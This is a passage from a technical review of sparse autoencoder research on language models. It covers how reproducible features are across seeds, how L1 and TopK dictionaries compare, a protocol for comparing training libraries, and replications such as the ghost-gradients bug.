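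The studies agree that features overlap less between seeds as $k$ increases, so a baseline measured at one value of $k$ can't be reused at another. Paulo and Belrose found this pattern, and in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 cut the share of features that recur in nearly every run from 62% to 50%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after 1 billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, about 56% at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$.

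Longer training makes features vary less between seeds, up to a point. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increased with training time. Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of features that almost never recur fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Increasing dictionary size can make features less or more reproducible across seeds. In early work, Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where going from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share that almost never recur across seeds from 6% to 47%. On layer 4 of GPT-2, the same increase lowered that share from 22% to 9%.

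A researcher with only one SAE can still make a fair guess about which features would reappear with a different random seed. *Neighbor Crowding* combines six statistics from a single run to predict stability. Given a randomly chosen stable feature and a randomly chosen unstable one, the prediction ranks the stable feature higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often each feature is active. Researchers can therefore screen released SAEs that were trained with only one seed.

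Most of these numbers probably understate the variation that a library comparison should allow for. Paulo and Belrose kept the order of the training data fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, but a second library will almost certainly shuffle the data differently. A fair baseline changes both the data order and the initial weights.

### What becomes of the others

Features that don't recur across seeds can still be interpretable. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted the feature's activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short fragments of longer words. Researchers studying the first SAE could have reported the citation feature in good faith, and a replication with another seed would have missed it.

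On average, though, unstable features matter little to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable and unstable features, including four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tor", and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, against 11% for stable features.

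Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. An SAE can represent a plane with many different sets of directions, so two runs may learn different ones. To test whether this could produce the pattern, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

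In GPT-2, the shared region is far larger than a plane. By the paper's measure, the unstable features span the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and equally large groups of stable features span about 620. Any two subspaces that large must overlap considerably. The result still suggests that a claim about a region of activation space is safer than one about a single direction within it, but the region may be too large for the claim to be specific.

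Another result seems to contradict the finding that unstable features hardly matter. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much removing each one raises the model's loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second TopK run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random.

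They traced this to massive activations, a few enormous values that many models produce on certain tokens. These values can put 70–99.9% of the variance of the activations along a single direction, and a TopK SAE has many equally good ways to rebuild it. Let $v$ be that direction and $u$ a direction at right angles to it. One feature pointing along $v$ does the job. So do these two:

$$d_1 = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u, \qquad d_1 + d_2 = v$$

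The sideways parts cancel, and since $u$ can be any perpendicular direction, each seed produces a different set of features. Removing $d_2$ alone leaves a large sideways error of $0.87\,u$, which makes $d_2$ look extremely important. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top feature and reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

The two findings are compatible because such features make up only about 1% of those alive, so Gerasimov and colleagues, who sampled features at random, would mostly have missed them. Delisle and Tan also found that, across the whole dictionary, more important features recur slightly more often. But researchers usually study features from the top of a ranking, where the problem is worst.

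This kind of instability also depends on choices that differ between libraries. Leaving out the first position of each text reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. So a library that drops the first token could find reproducible top features in one model and not in another. For an already trained SAE, the simplest remedy is to exclude from the ranking any features that point partly along the dominant direction. In the affected models, 78–96% of the new top 50 features then recurred.

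### Should TopK dictionaries be unique?

Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree with each other. It rests on the spark condition. A dictionary $D$ meets this condition at level $k$ if two different sets of activations, each with at most $k$ active features, never produce the same vector:

$$D f = D f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

By a known theorem, two dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their features if both reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset exactly with $k$ active features, and neither allows two different descriptions of the same vector with $k$ active features. A dictionary whose features satisfy $d_1 + d_2 = d_3 + d_4$ fails the second condition at $k = 2$, because either pair gives the same vector.

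We still need to show that TopK SAEs meet the condition. Suppose the encoder undoes the decoder, so that encoding $Df$ returns $f$ for every $f$ with at most $k$ active features. If two such vectors $f$ and $f'$ decoded to the same vector, the encoder would have to return both for one input. It can return only one, so $f = f'$.

The proof is sound, but real SAEs are far from meeting its premises. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, and Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ left about 11% of the variance unexplained. It also assumes a varied dataset, which contains $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ vectors for a dictionary of $m$ features. With 16,384 features and $k = 20$, the setting of Song and colleagues' best SAE on Pythia, that is about $10^{133}$ vectors, but they trained on 500 million. The theorem applies however an SAE achieves sparse activations and exact reconstruction, so it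 doesn't show that TopK will beat an L1 penalty on real data. Uniqueness can also fail when one direction dominates, as with a massive activation, which can be rebuilt in many ways.

Song and colleagues support the argument with a small simulation. They generated 8-dimensional data from 16 known features, three active at a time, and trained TopK and L1 SAEs with the correct number of features. The TopK SAEs recovered the true features with a mean similarity of 0.97, and the L1 SAEs with 0.63. Agreement between seeds ended up at similar values.

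The simulation may favor TopK because its true activations were drawn from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. An ordinary L1 SAE uses ReLU and can't produce negative activations, so it would need two opposite features for each true one. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps the sign. If the simulation's encoder did too, the L1 SAEs had too few features from the start, and the gap is weak evidence about the effect of hard sparsity.

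Larger simulations don't reproduce the advantage. Choi and colleagues used 768 dimensions, about 60 active features per example and only positive activations. When all features were equally common, the trained dictionaries had these mean similarities to the true one:

| True features | ReLU with L1 penalty | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
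| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The two types tie on the easiest problem, and L1 does better on the rest. Nobody knows which simulation is closer to a language model, so we can't use either to determine what happens on real activations.

### Is L1 or TopK more stable?

On real models, the two 2025 studies contradict each other. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty share more features between seeds than TopK SAEs do. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with mean similarities of 0.82 for TopK against 0.47 for L1 on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 against 0.57 on Gemma 2 2B. Almost everything else about the studies differs as well:

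| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Share of features with encoder and decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | Mean absolute decoder similarity |
| Models for this comparison | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B |
| Features | 32,768 in the main experiment | 16,384 and 65,536 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion in the main experiment | 500 million |
| Sparsity | Controlled for | Setting with the highest score for each type |
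| Code | EleutherAI's library for the main experiment | L1 recipe based partly on dictionary_learning |

Paulo and Belrose's comparison of SAE types, in the last row, may also be a comparison of implementations. EleutherAI's library doesn't offer an L1 penalty, and the paper names no other training library, so the L1 SAEs presumably came from different code than the TopK SAEs.

Later work has tested several of these differences. Gerasimov and colleagues trained both types on GPT-2 with the same data and dictionary size, and scored them in the same way:

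| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

On GPT-2, L1 SAEs are clearly more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They explain less of the variance at that sparsity, but the L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 is also more stable than the TopK SAE with $k = 32$, which explains about the same amount with roughly a third as many active features. This suggests that the L1 SAEs don't agree only because they have learned less. Changing the similarity threshold did not alter the order of the SAE types.

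The choice of model doesn't explain the conflict either, at least for the most important features. Delisle and Tan tested both models that Song and colleagues used. On Pythia-160M, two L1 runs shared 97% of their top 50 features, while two TopK runs shared 9%. On Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 97% for L1 and 81% for TopK. These SAEs were small, with four times as many features as input dimensions, and were trained on only 5 million distinct activation vectors.

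Delisle and Tan also ran the most direct test of the cause. They added a penalty on activation size to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 and left the rest unchanged. Sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. The example with $d_1$ and $d_2$ explains why. Rebuilding $v$ takes a total activation of 2 with those two features and 1 with a single aligned feature. TopK limits only the number of active features, not their size, whereas an L1 penalty is twice as large for the pair. The experiment covers 50 of about 3,000 features, so it can't by itself account for the difference across whole dictionaries.

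Dead features are therefore the most likely reason for Song and colleagues' result. Their mean includes every feature, and they report that their L1 SAEs had more dead or nearly dead features than their TopK SAEs. If live features in both types had a mean similarity of 0.8 and dead ones 0.1, an L1 SAE with 47% dead features would score 0.47, even if its live features agreed as well as those of a TopK SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with a loss that revives dead features, and Delisle and Tan counted only live ones. Dead features also reversed SAEBench's finding about absorption, so it would not be surprising if they caused this reversal too.

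Song and colleagues' choice of settings may have added to the gap between TopK and L1 SAEs. On Pythia, the best TopK SAE had the smallest $k$ they tried, and the best L1 SAE had the largest penalty. Sparser settings might have improved both scores, perhaps by different amounts. On Gemma, the best settings for both fell inside the ranges tried, and TopK still scored higher.

Nobody seems to have published a rescoring of Song and colleagues' SAEs without the dead features, or a test that trains L1 and TopK SAEs with their code at equal sparsity. Either would take little compute on Pythia-160M. Choi and colleagues criticize studies of consistency for differing in dictionary size, sparsity and training, and they test seven methods under one protocol. They describe L1 and TopK as having similar strengths on language models. For now, the evidence favors L1 for live features on GPT-2 and for the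 most important features on several models. How stable a whole L1 dictionary looks probably depends on how well the library prevents dead features.

### A figure credited to the wrong SAE type

Song and colleagues, citing Paulo and Belrose, write that overlap between seeds can be as low as 30% for "Standard SAEs", by which they mean ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The 30% figure comes from SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, which Paulo and Belrose don't describe that way. They compared L1 with TopK only on GPT-2, where the L1 SAEs had the larger overlap.

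The 30% figure almost certainly comes from TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose contrast their results with earlier reports that GPT-2 SAEs share more than 90% of their features. They partly attribute the difference to those SAEs using ReLU "instead of TopK", and the library they used trains TopK SAEs.

The figure is some of the strongest evidence that TopK SAEs can be unstable. "Standard" may just have been a loose word for "ordinary", but a reader who takes it as defined will mistake the figure for evidence that L1 SAEs are unstable and that switching to TopK would help, which is what Song and colleagues argue.

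### One seed for every Gemma Scope SAE

A shared seed can make features look more stable than they are. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky et al., 2024) used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between its SAEs for adjacent layers, with good results. The natural interpretation is that the model carries the same features from one layer to the next.

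Paulo and Belrose then learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. If two SAEs have the same shape and are initialized by the same code, the same seed gives them identical starting weights. Feature 500 at layer 10 and feature 500 at layer 11 would begin as the same vector. Adjacent layers have similar activations, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so training may push both copies in similar directions. Some of the matches could therefore result from the identical starting weights. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results likely depend on the shared seed.

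It is unknown how much the matches between layers depend on the SAEs having started from the same random initialization. Gerasimov's team, which includes Balagansky, later matched features between adjacent layers of GPT-2 and found that stable features, which recur across seeds, were much more likely than unstable ones to have a counterpart in the next layer. The directions of stable features can't be the result of one particular initialization, so at least some of the continuity between layers is probably real. Retraining the SAE for one Gemma layer with a new seed and repeating the matching would test this directly. If most matched features have the same index in both of the original SAEs, that would also be evidence that the matches depend on the shared initialization.

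The same thing can happen by accident when a library's example script sets a fixed seed. Two groups that run the script unchanged on the same model start from identical weights, so their dictionaries will probably agree more than those from two runs with different seeds. A third group using another library starts from different weights. If its dictionary agrees less with the other two, that would look like an effect of the code, even if the code made no difference.

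## Running a controlled comparison of two implementations

A controlled comparison changes the code and holds everything else fixed, including the activations and the scoring program. It has five steps:

1. Load one library's trained weights into the other and check that the outputs match.
2. Start both training programs from the same weights, feed them the same data in the same order, and find the step at which they diverge.
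3. Train several seeds in each library with matched L0, data and compute.
4. Compare feature overlap within each library and between the two.
5. Repeat the analysis behind the scientific claim on every SAE.

A search in December 2026 found no published study that trains the same SAE type in two or more libraries with several seeds in each. Researchers have carried out parts of this design. Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds within one library, and other teams have swapped a single part of a training recipe or repeated a downstream analysis across seeds, but none of them measured the overlap between libraries.

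### Loading one library's weights into the other

This step needs a converter that maps each parameter to its counterpart, transposing and rescaling where necessary. The researcher then runs the same activation vectors through both programs and compares the encoder's values before the activation function, the feature activations and the reconstructions, in that order. The first of these to differ narrows the search for the mistake.

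Trained weights make a better test than newly initialized ones. Many recipes start the biases at zero, so a program that ignored the decoder bias would pass a test on untrained weights. Converting SAEs in both directions also helps. If only library B has a separate threshold for each feature, an SAE from A can work perfectly in B, but converting one from B to A loses its thresholds.

The weight matrices don't contain all the necessary settings. SAELens can reproduce the matching-pursuit SAE from another library, Overcomplete, only if the user sets the residual threshold to 0, makes the encoder stop when it picks the same feature twice, and caps the number of steps at the desired L0. For a BatchTopK SAE, the other library also has to use the saved threshold.

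Anyone who studies SAEs from several libraries needs this step, even if they don't train any SAEs themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) used public SAEs from sparsify and dictionary_learning and ran each one with the encoding procedure from its own library.

### Finding the step at which training diverges

One run per library is enough here. The researcher saves a sequence of activation batches so that both programs train on identical numbers, copies one set of starting weights into both, and turns off anything random, such as restarts of dead features. Both programs then log the loss, the gradients and the weights at every step. The first difference usually points to one part of the code:

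| First difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Loss at the first step | Loss scaling or data normalization |
| Gradients at the first step, with equal losses | An approximate gradient, such as JumpReLU's with a different bandwidth |
| Weights after the first update, with equal gradients | Adam's $\epsilon$, gradient clipping or the resetting of decoder lengths |
| A sudden gap at a later step | A schedule or dead-feature routine that starts there |
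| A tiny gap that grows slowly | Rounding |

Two correct programs may not agree exactly throughout a run. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) cloned training runs of a different kind of network, a world model, and changed only the attention kernel. One swap gave bit-for-bit identical results for 100 steps. Another introduced a difference of about 0.000000015 at the first step, after which the runs diverged.

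TopK SAEs can amplify such differences, because a feature that narrowly misses the top $k$ contributes nothing. In the public TopK SAEs that Li measured, the best-scoring feature left out typically missed the cutoff by 0.008 to 0.018. If these gaps follow an exponential distribution with a median of 0.013, a rounding error of 0.000001 would change the selected features on about one token in 19,000, or roughly once every five batches of 4,096 tokens. The two programs would then compute slightly different gradients, and their weights would diverge.

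Repeating the test in 64-bit arithmetic should delay a divergence caused by rounding, but not one caused by a different formula. At either precision, the test can't show whether the finished dictionaries differ more than dictionaries trained with different seeds do. Checking that requires full training runs.

### Training several seeds at matched L0

Each seed should change both the initial weights and the order of the data. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this with five SAEs per setting. It uses separate seeds for random choices in its measurements, to keep training noise separate from measurement noise.

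The full runs shouldn't reuse the shared initial weights from the divergence test. Li trained six runs from different initial weights, plus two that shared initial weights but saw the data in different orders. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, the two runs with shared initial weights had 30% of their features in common, compared with about 20% for runs with different ones. This is only one pair, but it suggests that matching initial weights across libraries would increase the overlap between their features and could hide differences caused by the libraries.

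L0 is the most important quantity to match, and the same program should measure it for both libraries on the same tokens. Suppose two libraries differ only in whether they sum or average the loss, and the same sparsity coefficient gives an L0 of 32 in the first and 80 in the second. In the TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, raising $k$ by that much made fewer features recur across seeds. The second library would therefore look less reproducible, and its features would probably match the first library's poorly. Correcting the coefficient would remove both differences.

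Even a small mismatch in L0 can matter. *Sparse but Wrong* describes a toy model with five true features, two of them active on average. An SAE that started from the correct features but had an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2 learned to mix one feature into the other four. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. In a larger toy model with a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. The library with the lower error could therefore have learned worse features.

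How L0 changes during training also matters. In that toy model, an SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to the correct 11 kept many wrong features, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right ones. The schedules in OpenMOSS's library and sparsify therefore go in the safer direction, since they reduce $k$ during training.

TopK users can set L0 directly through $k$. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a controller that tracks a smoothed L0 and adjusts the sparsity coefficient during training. It changes the coefficient by at most 0.03% per step, and by a hundredth of that while L0 is already moving toward the target. The controller is part of the training code, so both libraries need the same one.

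Training until both libraries reach the same loss is a poor way to match compute. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss leveled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between TopK dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Training runs from two libraries, stopped at the same loss, could therefore be at very different stages of that rise.

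Matching two implementations by training time is no better. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) kept the data, 20 initial seeds and the learning rate the same, but replaced updates on the full dataset with updates on random batches of 4,096 samples. The runs reached the same end state in 573 seconds instead of 36,546. The code change had no effect on the result, but the SAEs in that end state fail to recover the features in the data, so the finding may not hold where training succeeds. A library comparison should match the number of training vectors, the batch size and the number of updates.

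SAEs with the same L0 can have different numbers of live features. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs from ten initializations, with the same batches in the same order, and then changed how the weights were initialized. L0 stayed at about 64, but the median number of live features fell from 2,864 to 2,106. If two libraries differ this much, a comparison of their features should include only live ones and report the number of dead ones separately.

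### Overlap within and between libraries

Five seeds in each of two libraries give ten SAEs and 45 pairs: ten within library A, ten within library B and 25 between the libraries. The following numbers are invented to illustrate two possible outcomes. Each figure is the average share of features that a pair has in common, with the range across pairs in parentheses. The gap is the average of the two within-library figures minus the between-library figure.

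| Illustrative outcome | Within A | Within B | Between A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of a library effect | 61% (58–64%) | 59% (56–62%) | 59% (55–63%) | 1 point |
| Library effect | 61% (58–64%) | 59% (56–62%) | 45% (42–48%) | 15 points |

In the first outcome, switching libraries changes the features about as much as switching seeds. In the second, about 60% of the features remain after switching seeds but only 45% after switching libraries, a quarter fewer than the seed alone would leave.

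The gap can miss one kind of library effect, a difference in reproducibility. If runs of A share 70% of their features with each other, runs of B share 50%, and runs of A share 60% with runs of B, the gap is zero even though A is more reproducible than B.

We can test whether a gap could be due to chance by ignoring the library labels and splitting the ten runs into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways. If the library makes no difference, the real split is no more likely than any other to have the largest gap. In the second outcome, every within-library overlap is higher than every between-library one, so the real split has the largest gap. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. In the first outcome, perhaps 40 of the 126 splits would have a gap of at least one point, so a gap of that size is no evidence of an effect. Three seeds per library allow only ten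 splits, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance 10% of the time.

A range for the gap comes from resampling the runs a few thousand times. Each resample draws five runs from each library at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the gap. The calculation must leave out pairs that match a run with its own copy, since their overlap is always 100%. With only five runs per library, the range is rough.

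Both calculations shuffle runs, not pairs, because the 45 overlaps come from only ten independent runs. Suppose one run of A has many dead features. It lowers four of the ten overlaps within A and five of the 25 between the libraries, and resampling pairs would treat those nine low values as nine separate pieces of evidence. To see how much this matters, suppose each run raises or lowers all its overlaps by its own fixed amount, and these amounts have standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard error of the between-library average is then

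$$\text{from runs: } \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{5}+\frac{\sigma^2}{5}} \approx 0.63\,\sigma \qquad\qquad \text{from pairs: } \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{25}} \approx 0.28\,\sigma$$

Treating the pairs as independent makes the average look more than twice as precise as it is, but it can make the gap look less precise than it is. A bad run lowers the overlaps on both sides of the subtraction, and in this simple model its effect cancels completely. Resampling pairs doesn't account for this cancellation, so it can make a real gap look uncertain.

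Choi and colleagues compare SAE types within narrow bands of L0, as a library comparison should, but they calculate their standard deviations for consistency across pairs of seeds. In one group of SAEs on Pythia-160M with an L0 near 32, the mean similarity between seeds is 0.82 for ReLU and 0.78 for TopK, with standard deviations of 0.01 or less. That 0.04 difference probably exceeds the uncertainty under any reasonable calculation, but a difference of 0.01 might not.

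### Repeating the analysis behind the claim

A claim can hold even when two implementations learn features with little overlap. *SALVE* (2025) trained ten autoencoders on the same classifier, with different seeds and data shuffling. They learned different features, but when the researchers suppressed the features for one class at a time, the classifier responded in nearly the same way with all ten, and the same classes were the hardest to suppress. This finding has a good chance of holding in another library if sparsity is matched. Matching is necessary because the sparsity coefficient strongly affected which features the autoencoders learned.

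Other claims fail across seeds within one library. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them on SAEBench. On nine of the scores, each seed had a different best variant. A second library might well produce yet another best variant, but that would not be evidence that the library caused the change.

For a yes-or-no claim, five seeds per library can detect only a large effect. Suppose the claim holds in all five SAEs from library A and one of the five from library B. Runs from different libraries disagree in 20 of 25 pairs, compared with four of 20 pairs from the same library. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a probability of about 5% of a split at least this uneven by chance alone. If the claim holds in four SAEs from A and one from B, the probability is about 21%, so the result is inconclusive.

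It's also easy to bias the analysis without noticing. If the claim is that a model has a feature for flattery, someone must decide which feature in each new dictionary counts, and a more lenient choice for one library can create or hide a difference. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, guards against this by writing its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code and storing a timestamped fingerprint of that code before training any of the networks used for the final test. A library comparison could do the same before training the ten SAEs.

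### Testing against known features

If two libraries find different features in a language model, researchers can't tell which is right because they don't know the model's true features. Synthetic data solves this problem because researchers generate the feature directions themselves. They combine these directions into artificial activations, train SAEs on the activations, and compare each SAE's dictionary with the original directions.

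SynthSAEBench, an extension of SAELens, is the largest standard test of this kind described so far for SAEs. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. To make one activation, the program first chooses which features are active. The most common have a probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to occur together. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At most one child of the same parent can be active. The program then draws a strength $c_i$ for each active feature and adds up the directions $d_i$ and a constant vector $b$:

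$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

On average, 34 features are active. The SAEs have only 4,096 features because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a real SAE always has fewer features than the true number in a language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE types at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but found the best features. Their features detected the true ones with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but its features got worse. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well.

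Several of these results match findings in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs learn good features but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit SAEs do the opposite, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well. The benchmark therefore seems a fair guide to large differences between SAE types. But these findings were already known, and reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting new ones. The ranking can also depend on the synthetic data. When the strength of each feature varied a lot, plain L1 SAEs learned the directions closest to the true ones.

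Training details also affect results on SynthSAEBench. For Matryoshka SAEs, the researchers replaced the usual loss for reviving dead features with a separate one for each nested part of the dictionary, which improved the SAEs, especially at low L0. For JumpReLU, they followed DeepMind's original procedure but set both the starting threshold and the bandwidth to 1.0, a hundred times the values in SAELens' example for language models. A library's defaults could therefore fail on SynthSAEBench and work well on Gemma, or the reverse. Comparing two libraries on the benchmark requires explicitly using the same settings in both.

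The benchmark has a big advantage over a language model for this comparison because the spread between seeds was too small to see in the plots for most SAE types, so a modest library effect should stand out. Ten SAEs would take about three hours on one H100, a data-center graphics card. The data satisfy the assumption behind SAEs, that features are directions that add up, so it would be a bad sign if an SAE failed to recover the features.

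Success would be less informative, since real features may not all be single directions, and nobody knows how many there are or how strongly they are correlated. The artificial activations also vary little in length, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, so they include nothing like the very long first-token vectors of many language models. A library that handles those vectors badly could still get a perfect score.

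## Tracing a disagreement to its cause: replications and bugs that changed a finding

Researchers have traced several disagreements about SAEs to one line of code or one term in a loss without first training ten SAEs. Usually somebody rebuilt a method from its description, got a different result and looked for the reason. Context length explained the disagreement between Marks and Bloom, and Anthropic's misprinted initialization range could easily have caused another. In the cases below, finding the cause changed what researchers believed about a training method or the language model itself.

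### Ghost gradients and a helpful bug

A dead feature gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it usually stays dead. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling, which means periodically giving dead features new weights. In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients instead, an extra loss term that gives dead features a gradient of their own. For each activation vector $x$, the code does the following:

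1. It computes the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$, the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.
2. It runs the SAE again with only the dead features and replaces the ReLU with an exponential. If $h_i$ is feature $i$'s value before the activation function, the output is $g = \sum_{i\,\text{dead}} e^{h_i} d_i$.
3. It multiplies $g$ by a number $s$ that makes it half as long as $r$.
4. It computes the squared error between $r$ and $sg$, then multiplies it by a number $c$ that makes it equal to the ordinary reconstruction loss.
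5. It adds the result to the total loss.

The code treats $s$ and $c$ as constants when it computes gradients. The exponential has a positive slope even when $h_i$ is negative, where a ReLU's slope would be zero. Because $sg$ is only half as long as the residual, the loss usually falls if the dead features' outputs grow, so training pushes those features toward becoming active.

Anthropic reported that ghost gradients left very few dead features, often none, and that the SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live features. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute. But in very large SAEs more than half the features could die even with resampling, so a smaller SAE with ghost gradients was often a better use of compute.

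A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug. For the first $K$ steps of training, its code had marked every feature as dead, so the ghost loss had also acted on live features. When the team removed the bug, the ordinary training loss got worse. The team also narrowed its claim, because ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones.

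The January description does not include marking every feature as dead, so anyone who followed it correctly built a different method from the one Anthropic had presumably tested. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from April 2024, includes a replication by Senthooran Rajamanoharan. He compared loss recovered at each L0 and found that ghost gradients, as described, did better than training with no remedy for dead features but typically worse than resampling.

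### Why fewer dead features meant larger updates

Rajamanoharan found a likely cause by working out the gradient. For a dead feature's decoder vector it is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,c\,s\,e^{h_i}\,(r - s g), \qquad s = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{2\lVert g\rVert}$$

The encoder's gradient contains the same factor $s$. Since $sg$ is always half as long as $r$, the length of $r - sg$ is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of $r$, and $c$ is between about 0.44 and 4. Those limits hold for any number of dead features, but $s$ has no such limits. More dead features make $g$ longer, which makes $s$ smaller.

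Suppose $n$ dead features write equally strongly in the same direction. Then $g$ is $n$ times as long as it would be for one feature, and both $s$ and each feature's gradient are $n$ times smaller. Google DeepMind describes this inverse relationship. If only one feature in a wide SAE is dead, its update is orders of magnitude larger than it would be if many were dead.

The relationship is weaker if the dead features' decoder vectors point in unrelated directions, since $g$ then grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Real dead features are probably closer to the first case, because on any one token the ghost loss pushes all their decoder vectors the same way, so they should come to share a component. With 10,000 dead features, an average cosine similarity of 0.01 makes $g$ about ten times as long as it would be if the directions were unrelated.

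Rajamanoharan saw no reason why the push needed to revive one feature should depend on how many others are dead. His fix was to multiply the ghost loss by the fraction of features that are dead. If the SAE has $m$ features, each dead feature's gradient is then proportional to

$$\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{m}$$

so the number of dead features cancels. For an SAE with 10,000 features that write in the same direction, the relative gradients are:

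| Features marked as dead | Original loss | Loss × dead fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |
| 10,000 (Anthropic's bug) | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |

The bottom row suggests why the bug helped. When every feature was marked as dead, each one got the smallest possible push. DeepMind's experiments fit this explanation. Results with the original loss kept improving as Rajamanoharan lengthened the period in which all features counted as dead from 0 to 100,000 steps, but the length hardly mattered with the rescaled loss.

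Adam rescales gradients, so a constant factor on the ghost loss would cancel for a feature that gets no other gradient. The factor can still matter when a dead feature starts firing again. If the feature's ghost gradients were 100 times as large as its ordinary ones, Adam's first updates after the revival would be about 100 times too small. With the usual setting of $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the update size would take roughly 9,000 training steps to recover fully, and the feature might die again in the meantime. Nobody seems to have tested this.

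The rescaled loss worked about as well as resampling, and neither was clearly better at L0 values between 20 and 100. Google DeepMind saw similar results on models ranging from a one-layer model to Pythia 2.8B, but kept resampling as its default.

The comparison also depended on the type of activation. Resampling did relatively better on MLP neuron activations, and ghost gradients on the MLP layer's output. This surprised the researchers, because the output is just a linear map of those activations plus a constant. They suspected that they had not tuned the settings well enough for each. Two groups using identical code could therefore have disagreed about ghost gradients because one trained on neuron activations and the other on layer outputs.

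The exponential also occasionally made DeepMind's training blow up, when a feature on the dead list fired strongly. An input of 10 to the activation function becomes about 22,000 after exponentiation. The team capped the exponential at 1, which leaves truly dead features unaffected, and the problem did not return. Training had blown up more often when the ghost loss acted on all features, so Anthropic's bug might have ruined training in another group's code.

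### Anthropic's reassessment in March 2024

In March 2024, Anthropic reported that several of its earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference, because it had since fixed bugs and made other changes that lowered the training loss. In notes at the top of its January and February posts, it listed ghost gradients, Adam's $\beta_1$ setting and pruning as topics on which its views had changed.

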